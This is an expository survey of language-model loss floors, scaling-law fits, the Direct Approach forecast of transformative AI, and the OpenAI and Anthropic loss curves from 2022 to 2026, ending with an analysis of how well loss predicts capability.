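At 3.8 billion parameters, the upper end of the 117 runs' range, this term is already lower than the Chinchilla law's floor for a model of any size. The runs couldn't expose the conflict because none had anything like unlimited data. For a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 0.23 and the Farseer law about 0.075.

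Luo and colleagues then trained three models with more compute than any of the 117 runs. The Farseer law's predictions were off by about 1% or less, and the closest was off by 0.12%. The Chinchilla law's predictions were 1.7% to 3.5% too high, so its floor is probably too high for code. Luo and colleagues had expected code models to stop benefiting from extra size sooner than models of ordinary text, but found no sign of this.

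None of that establishes a floor of zero, since the best model's loss was still 0.254. Luo and colleagues argue separately for a floor near zero, because almost every passage of 4,095 tokens in a finite collection of code occurs only once, so the next token is certain within that collection. This is true, but it describes a model that has memorised its training data. A programmer writing new code can still choose between several sensible names for a variable or several orders for the same steps, and a model could not know the choice in advance, however much of other people's code it had trained on. The suggestion that there may be "no theoretical performance ceiling for scaling" is based more on the formula than on the measurements.

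### How much a good fit leaves open

Even with a single formula, different constants can fit the same training runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to each of four published sets of training runs by the standard method, which starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed 14-fold between equally good fits in one set and 146-fold in another.

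Two invented laws show how this can happen. Law 1 gives a loss of 1.5 + 1.5·C^(−0.15) and law 2 gives a loss of 1.6 + 1.41·C^(−0.17), where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's compute.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1, floor 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Law 2, floor 1.6 | 3.01 | 2.55 | 2.24 | 2.04 |

Law 2's higher floor and steeper slope almost cancel out, so the two laws' predictions stay within 0.4% of each other over a thousandfold range. Beyond that range they diverge. Reaching a loss of 1.65 takes about 70 times as much compute under law 2 as under law 1, and a loss of 1.55 is possible only under law 1.

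Better fitting would remove some of the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. The standard method missed the best fit in all four data sets, with a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But on an artificial data set, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-best fits, and they provide an algorithm that can guarantee this range for simple laws. The standard error of 0.03 on the refitted Chinchilla floor covers only the scatter of the data, assuming the formula is correct.

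A curve can also change slope after the last measurement. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), proposed a formula for curves made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With a single bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the loss or another score, x is the scale, d is the scale at which the curve bends, f is how gradual the bend is, and c₁ is the change in slope. Well before the bend, x/d is small, the expression in brackets is almost exactly 1, and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor. If f is 0.2, the expression in brackets differs from 1 by only one part in 100,000 when x is a tenth of d. Runs that stop there contain almost no information about c₁, so the curve could get flatter or steeper at d without any sign of it in the data.

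A fitted scaling law cannot rule out a bend in the curve at losses lower than models have already reached. Measurements can rule out a bend within the range models have reached, which includes the loss people achieve when predicting text. If the curve bends at the lower loss where models' own writing or reasoning would match people's, researchers will have to train models past that point to see it.

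### The text, the training recipe and people

A loss curve can flatten well above the entropy of the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of training data. With strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its data, the loss fell as a power law of model size towards 3.43 nats per token. They lowered the estimated limit to 3.17 with the same data by combining many large, separately trained models, so 3.43 was the limit of one training recipe.

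The same distinction applies to the Chinchilla formula. If the model grows while the data stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^b. For 200 million tokens, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues put that level at about 3.7 nats, twice the value of E. A researcher who varied only model size and read the asymptote as the entropy of English would greatly overestimate that entropy.

Combining models may matter more as models get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the disagreement between separately trained models shrinks more slowly with size than the rest of their reducible loss. If that continues, the loss floor fitted to single models will become less useful for predicting what the same training methods can achieve when models are combined.

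Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs twice, with ordinary text making up 30% of the training data in one set and 70% in the other, and tested the models on the same code as before. Some ordinary text helped small models that had little code to learn from. At larger scales, the mixed-data loss curves began to flatten while the pure-code curve kept falling. The test code had the same entropy for all the models, so the flattening came from the training mixture.

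Human performance is a third quantity, separate from the recipe's limit and the text's entropy. People in guessing games score around 1.2 to 1.3 bits per character, far above every estimate for web text in the table. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, scores 1.32 on the August 2026 pages. The fitting procedure uses no measure of human ability, either at prediction or at thinking. E depends on how predictable writers are, which is why it is higher for poetry than for an encyclopedia. A curve that levelled off at E would therefore not be evidence of a limit set by human ability.

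### Small gains near the floor

As the reducible loss shrinks, further progress becomes hard to see in the total loss. Kaplan and colleagues imagined a training set with random tokens added. No model can predict these tokens, so they raise every model's loss by the same amount and make the differences between models harder to see. Suppose a model's loss on ordinary text falls 5%, from 2.0 to 1.9 nats. If the text also contains one random token, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, for every real one, each random token has a loss of about 10.8 nats. The average loss then falls from 6.41 to 6.36, less than 1%, although the model has improved just as much. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the distance from the floor is the more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in it might represent a large gain in quality.

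Real text contains similar noise, in choices of wording that no reader could predict. The blogger nostalgebraist has written of the "last tiny sliver of loss", where difficult abilities may lie because the tokens that depend on them are rare. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a hard piece of reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right result from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0022, less than a tenth of the standard error on the refitted Chinchilla floor. A model could therefore go from usually failing at such problems to usually solving them without a noticeable change in the loss curve.

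Some evidence for the argument comes from image models. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict pixels, then trained them further to recognise objects. Recognition kept improving with model size even where the loss on pixels had almost stopped falling. For text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models shrinks most slowly on the hardest tokens, which suggests that these tokens account for a growing share of the remaining reducible loss.

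But a rare surname, a price or the wording of a copyright notice can be hard to predict without requiring any reasoning. Much of large models' advantage over people in prediction seems to come from memory for such details, and the last part of the reducible loss could consist mostly of them too. In that case, a model could approach the floor and gain little except trivia. The arithmetic shows only that a large gain in ability could accompany a small drop in loss.

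The loss floor for real text is unknown, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has remarked, which makes the argument hard to test on such text. Researchers could instead generate text with a program that mixes random filler with problems whose answers follow from what came before, so that they would know the entropy exactly. They could then train a series of models ever closer to the floor and test them on separate problems of the same kind. If the argument is right, scores should keep rising while the total loss barely moves, and the remaining reduction in loss should come mainly from the tokens that contain answers.

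For ordinary text, researchers could sort the tokens in advance into names, formatting, facts and steps of reasoning, and track the loss on each group as models grow. They would also need to predict the larger models' scores on reasoning tests before training them, since almost any pattern can look convincing afterwards. If the loss kept falling only on names and formatting while the reasoning scores didn't improve, that would count against the argument.

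## Reading human level off the loss: the Direct Approach

Models matched people at next-word prediction so early on the loss curve that the match reveals little about the models' own work. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead places human level just above the curve's floor, where a model predicts human writing so well that its own writing would pass for a person's. The paper uses this point to estimate how much training compute would be enough for human-level work.

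Barnett had tried a simpler method in 2021, extending the trend in perplexity until it met an estimate of human level. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (transformative AI), Barnett explains that this attempt went wrong because it in effect treated the scaling law's floor as human level, and the law reaches that floor only with infinite compute. Human level therefore had to be slightly above the floor, and the new method, which Barnett named the Direct Approach, calculates how far above.

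The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI can program, because any weakness in its code would have been a clue. The reverse doesn't hold, since a Go program can play superbly in a style no expert would mistake for a person's. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to do their work.

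### Evidence per token

A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The two are equally likely at the start. If a person would have written the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, that token doubles the odds that the author is a person. The judge multiplies these ratios, so their logarithms add up, and this token contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence. Some tokens favour the wrong author, so the total goes up and down, but over a long text it tends to favour the right one.

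Let p be the person's probability for each token and q the model's. Over text that people wrote, the average evidence per token is

average of ln(p/q) = KL(p‖q) = L − E,

where L is the model's loss and E is the floor. The loss above the floor is therefore the average amount by which each token gives the model away. A judge who wants odds of R to 1 needs about

ln R / (L − E) tokens.

For odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. That takes 46 tokens if the model's loss is 0.1 nats above the floor, and 4,600 if it is 0.001 nats above. The exact average is a little lower, 45 instead of 46 in the first case, because the judge occasionally reaches the required confidence in the wrong answer. This procedure is a standard statistical method called the sequential probability ratio test, and no other method is as reliable with fewer tokens on average.

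### Human judges

The ideal judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write each token. Because real judges know less, Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, which multiplies the number of tokens needed by the same factor. A judge who notices only one clue in fifty has a slowdown of 50 and needs 2,300 tokens where the ideal judge needs 46.

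Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of the factor, so they took their values from a poll of staff at Epoch AI, the research organisation where they worked, which studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it.

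Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, pointed out that nobody can calculate how likely a person is to write a phrase that has never appeared before, so nobody knows how fast the ideal judge would be. Liu suggested asking people to tell two language models apart, since both sets of probabilities would then be known, and meanwhile made an estimate from an online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes, exchanging about 30 to 50 tokens, then guessed whether they had talked to a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, which Liu converted to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should get about 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the players were not trained judges and the game used several models whose developers had not published their training compute.

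The slowdown also weakens the assumption behind the method, because indistinguishable writing is good evidence of competence only if the judge would have caught the defects that matter. A model needs less compute to pass as human with a less attentive judge, but a judge who misses 49 clues out of 50 may also miss a faulty proof or invented data.

### From text length to compute

The next choice is how long the text has to pass as human. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, a program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise it as a program and nearly all games are shorter than that. For transformative AI, they chose the task of writing scientific papers because they think automating science would transform the economy. Epoch AI's range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

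The Chinchilla law then converts length into compute. When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.154), so the length of text that passes as human grows as C^0.154. A hundred times the compute only doubles that length. Liu assumes a slowdown of 10, odds of 10 to 1 and an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, and calculates that its text passes as human for about 170 tokens, less than the abstract of many papers. Reaching the length of a 4,000-word paper would take two billion times as much compute, or 4 × 10^34 operations. At GPT-4's assumed cost of $10 million, that would cost about 200 years of world economic output if chips and algorithms never improve. Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

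Barnett reached a similar range by asking how long a coherent text Chinchilla could write. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50, and can then extend the curve to the length of a paper. Barnett's central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 operations with the algorithms of 2022, with 10^40 as "a reasonable hard upper bound". In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett later gave a distribution centred near 10^32, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

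These numbers depend heavily on the fitted law. With the corrected Chinchilla constants from 2024, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.08 nats above the floor instead of 0.14, and that gap would shrink faster, as C^(−0.178). Liu's paper would then take about 2 × 10^32 operations, roughly 200 times fewer. Under either fit, the model's loss would have to come within 0.005 nats per token of the floor. The standard error on the corrected floor is six times as large, so nobody could tell from a measured loss when the model had come that close.

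Internet text may also be a poor guide to scientific text. One reader of Barnett's post asked what would happen if developers had already used all the scientific papers they could get. Training on more web pages might keep reducing the average loss without making the model better at science.

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projected growth in spending, chips and algorithms. Because the requirement is an upper bound, Epoch AI lowered it towards 10^25 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. The size of this adjustment is a judgement. The resulting forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029. When Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) tried other plausible values for the slowdown and the text length, the median moved a few decades later.

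That median date is still in the future. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since GPT-4, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it had reached about 10^29 operations by the end of 2026, less than any of the central estimates above. Yet AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics by then. This is consistent with an upper bound, since a system can do expert work without writing like a person. But developers had also trained these systems with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how far predicting human text alone would take them.

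### Predicting human text and producing it

The loss measures evidence in text that people wrote, whereas the judge has to recognise text that the model wrote. Liu also assumes that the average evidence per token is about equal in the two when the model is close to human, but it can differ greatly. Suppose a model predicts perfectly, except that it reserves 1% of its probability at every step for tokens no person would write. Its loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, so the formula implies that the judge needs 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. But when the model writes, such a token appears after about 100 tokens on average and immediately reveals that the text is not human. For such a model, the supposed upper bound on compute would be too low.

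A reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) describes a related argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that each token a model writes takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from. For example, ChatGPT might write in a chess commentary that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then continue as though it had been. Others replied that people make such mistakes too, and that a model that can notice and correct them won't necessarily drift. One of them suggested testing the argument by having a model play several games in a row, since its play should get steadily worse if LeCun is right.

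### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in the post that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so the ability needed to predict text well enough to pass as human at any length need not stop at human level. Human level looks like a ceiling because a model that passed this test would write only as well as the people it learned from.

One example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. The writer can pick 101 and 103, multiply them and put 10,403 first, but a predictor that sees 10,403 has to factor it. The difference is extreme with hash functions, which turn any input into a scrambled string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who writes the hash before the input needs no special ability, while a good predictor would have to break the function. Similarly, scientists learn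 the result they report by doing the experiment, but a predictor has to work it out from the description of the method.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* extends this to text that people post but don't think up, such as games between copies of the chess program Stockfish. To predict the moves, a model would have to play as well as Stockfish. In 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday, again used the difference between writing text and predicting it to argue that the smartest author's ability doesn't limit the model's.

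These examples show that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human level, but not that any model will improve that far. One critic of Yudkowsky's post saw no reason to think that current architectures, at any realistic size, could ever predict so well. The hash example supports the critic, because no feasible model will reverse a good hash function, however much its training rewards it for doing so. The example also shows that the floor of a fitted curve can be higher than the true entropy. The hash almost completely determines the input, so the input's true entropy given the hash is close to zero. But every feasible model will have a high loss on it, and a curve fitted to those models will count that loss as irreducible.

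*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics answered that human brains also learn by predicting sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. They attributed the differences between people and models to data, architecture and limits on computation. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being human isn't enough to do the model's task. The guessing games support this narrower claim, since people do worse at the task than small models.

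*On the future of language models* accepts that prediction is harder than imitation, but its case for a slowdown near human level is based on what the model writes, not on what it could work out. The essay suggests that an ideal predictor might know more about the world than humanity does, including which untested scientific theories are promising. But if a text began to describe radically new science, the predictor might continue it as fiction or error, because such texts usually are.

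Yudkowsky's post compares the model to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes. On this view, human-like output is a role, and other instructions or further training could bring out more of the ability behind it, though how much more is an empirical question. Experiments on Go and chess show that systems trained to imitate players can sometimes beat them.

A model could surpass individual human ability in some ways without hidden knowledge. Human experts specialise, so a model that equalled the best expert in every field would be more capable than any one person. Models can also spend more time on a problem. If a model's first answer is as good as a person's first answer, many rounds of checking and revision could make it better than most people's. *On the future of language models* notes that this alone might not take the model beyond what groups of people could do by working slowly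 and carefully.

### Three points on one diagram

The dispute is easier to follow on a graph. The horizontal axis shows loss on English web text in bits per character, decreasing from left to right. The vertical axis shows the share of hard expert problems solved.

A typical reader is on the left, at about 1.3 bits, and near the bottom. An expert mathematician is almost directly above the typical reader, because mathematical training probably does little to improve predictions of ordinary web pages. A perfect model of human text is far to the right, at the loss floor, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits. On Liu's assumptions, the Direct Approach's threshold for a scientific paper is less than 0.002 bits to the left of the perfect model.

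The perfect model's problem-solving ability depends on how people use it. If it continues ordinary web pages, it solves about as many problems as their authors would. If it continues the work of experts, it solves about as many as the experts would, and training it towards correct answers could raise that number. As developers add compute, their models get better at predicting text. GPT-Neo-125M already predicted text better than the typical reader, and a model may match the expert at solving problems anywhere between GPT-Neo-125M's loss and the lowest possible loss.

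## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, 2022 to 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, along with the abilities that appeared at each level of loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them to support a proposal that AI companies limit development partly by loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied two weeks later with its own curve. Both curves cover some of the most capable models in the world, so they link loss to advanced abilities that small research models never had.

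### Loss and ability at OpenAI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. With the best possible coding, the average code length equals the loss, with both measured in bits. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

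OpenAI measured loss on internal source code that the models had not seen in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the loss values with the abilities that Pachocki connects to them. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss, and the perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
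| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The two models' losses differ much less than their abilities do. The geometric average of the probability a model gives the right token is about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and about 47% at 0.76. Used as compressors, the first model would reduce a million tokens to about 179 kilobytes and the second to about 137.

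Pachocki says that solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on OpenAI's messaging system just after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them yet.

Pachocki also acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure. Each company uses its own data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Loss doesn't show how well a model can do a particular task. Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and near that limit a small improvement could be a large step.

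Losses on different data sets are a poor basis for comparing models' abilities. One of the code models that Luo and colleagues trained reached a loss of 0.254 on a different private codebase, far below OpenAI's best value, but it would not be expected to solve open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's curve also has no human baseline, because nobody has asked programmers to predict the company's code token by token. On web text, models much weaker than GPT-3.5 had already overtaken people, so every model in the table probably predicts code better than people do. The only human reference points are in the list of abilities. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the cybersecurity skills as expert-level, and an open problem is by definition one that no mathematician has solved. On some tasks, OpenAI's models therefore overtook human experts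 at a loss somewhere between 0.91 and 0.76.

### Three nearly flat years

OpenAI's loss fell unevenly. It dropped by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had a lower loss still.

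For almost three years, the curve looked much as the argument for a human-level ceiling predicts. GPT-4, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, could do many tasks about as well as an educated person, and its successors were hardly any better at predicting code.

But OpenAI's graph has dates on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. A company that finds better training methods can use them to lower the loss or to make an equally good model more cheaply. If it does the latter, the curve over time stays flat even though the methods have improved, so a flat stretch on such a graph isn't a bend in the scaling law.

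GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 when the rest of OpenAI's loss curve was flat, was larger than the models around it and had a clearly lower loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, gives its loss as about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. Although this is only one model, it supports the reading that OpenAI had not reached a limit on prediction. OpenAI had mostly released models that predicted no better than GPT-4 and improved them in other ways.

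The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. This could have happened in several ways, which would distort different parts of the graph.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model averages a loss of 0.91 nats per token, its total loss is 910 nats. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910 nats, but its average rises to 1.01. A reported average of 0.904 with the new tokenizer would then hide an improvement of about 11%. GPT-4o would be a better predictor than GPT-4, and the early part of the flat stretch would be partly an artifact of the tokenizer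 change.

Ord himself objects that using code as the test could exaggerate the drop in 2026. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Luo and colleagues found this kind of effect in their experiments, where the proportion of code in the training data changed how the loss on the same test code improved with scale.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters in practice by measuring the loss of 19 models with public weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text was newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov's estimate of how much ability depends on loss did not change with the collection. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though it can't rule it out for OpenAI's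 models, whose mix of training data may have changed more than that of the public models.

The test set was also small, as OpenAI admits, so a difference of 0.002 between two models is meaningless. But chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 on the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact, but accepts that it could be.

Even if the measurements are right, the share of the reducible loss removed in 2026 depends on the floor, which is unknown. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would be about a fifth of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.2, and almost half if it were 0.6.

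### Anthropic's curve and its counterexamples

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

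Loss fell at both companies in 2026, so a fault in one company's measurements is a less likely explanation. However, Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so the comparison does not resolve Ord's objection. oaoage notes that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

The Chinese report also quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, who said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and many used far less. Most of the models therefore used less than five times the 2 × 10^25 operations that Liu assumed for GPT-4. They included some of the most capable models of the year, so better data and methods must account for much of the progress. A curve over time combines the effects of compute, data and methods, so its slope does not give the exponent for compute alone.

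Kaplan accepts that loss is "an excellent research tool" and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. To show the effect of this, Kaplan compared losses with Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The figures below are the ones oaoage reports.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
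|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss in each row is for the pretrained model, while the index score is for the model after all its training. GPT-4o and o3 started from pretrained models with almost the same loss, but their final scores were 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models gained ten points in the same way, with almost no change in loss.

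GPT-4.5 is a different kind of counterexample because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

The same table contains some evidence that lower loss improves ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack o3's long written reasoning, and the one with the lower loss, by 0.028 nats, scored ten points higher. Better pretraining therefore seems to have improved ability when the later training was similar. At that rate, matching o3's score through lower loss alone would have required a loss of about 0.84, but OpenAI reached that score at a much higher loss. This is a rough calculation from two models, and differences in their later training may also have affected GPT-4.5's score.

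Kaplan also warns that companies can change a model's loss without changing what the model can do, for example by arranging the training differently or presenting the test text in another format. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to every token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. It could still be highly capable. A company would normally have no reason to make its loss look worse, but it would have one if regulators or competitors used loss to decide when it had to stop, so a plateau in published losses could then be deliberate.

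### A plateau in loss during a rise in ability

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.902 in the two years to the middle of 2025. Someone who followed only that curve might naturally have concluded that language models had nearly stopped improving, perhaps because they had learned most of what human text could teach them.

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete also accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

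The coincidence is closer when the companies are considered separately. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, pointed out that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI systems helping to write the code for their successors. nostalgebraist suspects the cause is simpler and that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The data for single companies are sparse and noisy, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

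On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress accelerated only once, in 2024, when its loss was almost flat. Its loss fell steeply in 2026, but with no equally visible acceleration in the index, though the November models may not yet be in the public data. The lower loss may still have kept progress going at a rate that reinforcement learning alone could not have sustained.

Loss doesn't capture written reasoning because of how researchers calculate it. Suppose the test text contains "17 × 24 = 408". The model has to give a probability to 408 as soon as it has read the equals sign, without first writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 and adding them. A reasoning model that writes out these steps may get the answer right every time while its loss on the original line stays the same. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finding and using such steps, so much of what it adds appears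 only when the model can write before answering. Consistent with this, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that a pretrained model's loss correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

The evidence from OpenAI fits poorly with the view that the flat loss was a human-level ceiling on learning from human text, which reinforcement learning then got around. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss during the plateau, and the loss of the 2026 models was much lower still. The flat stretch also began years after models had passed people at predicting web text. The counterexamples do support the weaker claim that OpenAI made most of its progress between 2023 and 2025 by means other than better prediction. Nobody knows how capable a model with GPT-4's loss would have become without those other means.

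### How far loss predicts ability

Despite these problems, loss has advantages that no exam has. Models have quickly reached the top scores on benchmarks for particular tasks, but none has been observed to reach the loss floor on ordinary text, so researchers can use the same test for years. Loss also covers everything in the text, including skills for which nobody has written a test. Lorica thinks loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

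Perplexity can also reflect progress that compute doesn't. Tenobrus, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued that perplexity is a better basis for tracking AI than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, the compute figure falls but the model's ability stays the same. McCandlish's remark about the size of Anthropic's training runs illustrates how misleading the compute figure could be.

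Ivanov's analysis gives the best estimate of how much loss explains on its own. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. All were reasoning models. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where the score is from Epoch AI's index and the loss is corrected for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best public models as a whole were improving by 13.3 points a year. About half of that progress, 52%, would therefore have continued at a fixed loss, though the interval runs from 35% to 75%.

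The 90% figure is for loss and release date together, so it does not measure how well loss alone predicts ability. Release date stands in for everything that improves over time, including reinforcement learning and the use of more computation when a model answers. Ivanov also left out models without reasoning, so the sample can't include changes like the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which added 22 points on Anthropic's index in about a year. Loss may be a good guide to ability while training methods stay the same, but it can fail badly when they change.

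Loss predicts scores on single tasks less reliably than it predicts an index that averages many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reanalysed published results for 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores could stay at chance level and then jump, or get worse as loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the pattern completely. An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when few of the tasks do, which may be why loss appears to predict an index more reliably.

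There is also a mathematical reason for caution. KIberblick refers to work from January 2026 in which researchers at Google DeepMind proved that a lower perplexity does not always belong to the more accurate model. The reason is that loss rewards appropriate confidence as well as correct guesses. Suppose every token has two possible values. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Model B is right only 70% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.7. Their losses are

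A: −0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 = 0.93 nats

B: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats.

Model B has a lower loss than model A although it makes more mistakes. Model A would have to be right about 87% of the time to match it without becoming less confident. A more confident model has a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence.

Another part of the proof shows that if a transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes an error. A single wrong token barely changes the average over a long sequence, even if it makes a proof invalid or stops a program from running. The result does not show that such sequences are common, and it gives no reason to think that perplexity usually picks the worse model. The difference between GPT-4.5 and o3 is a separate matter, because it arose mostly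 after pretraining.

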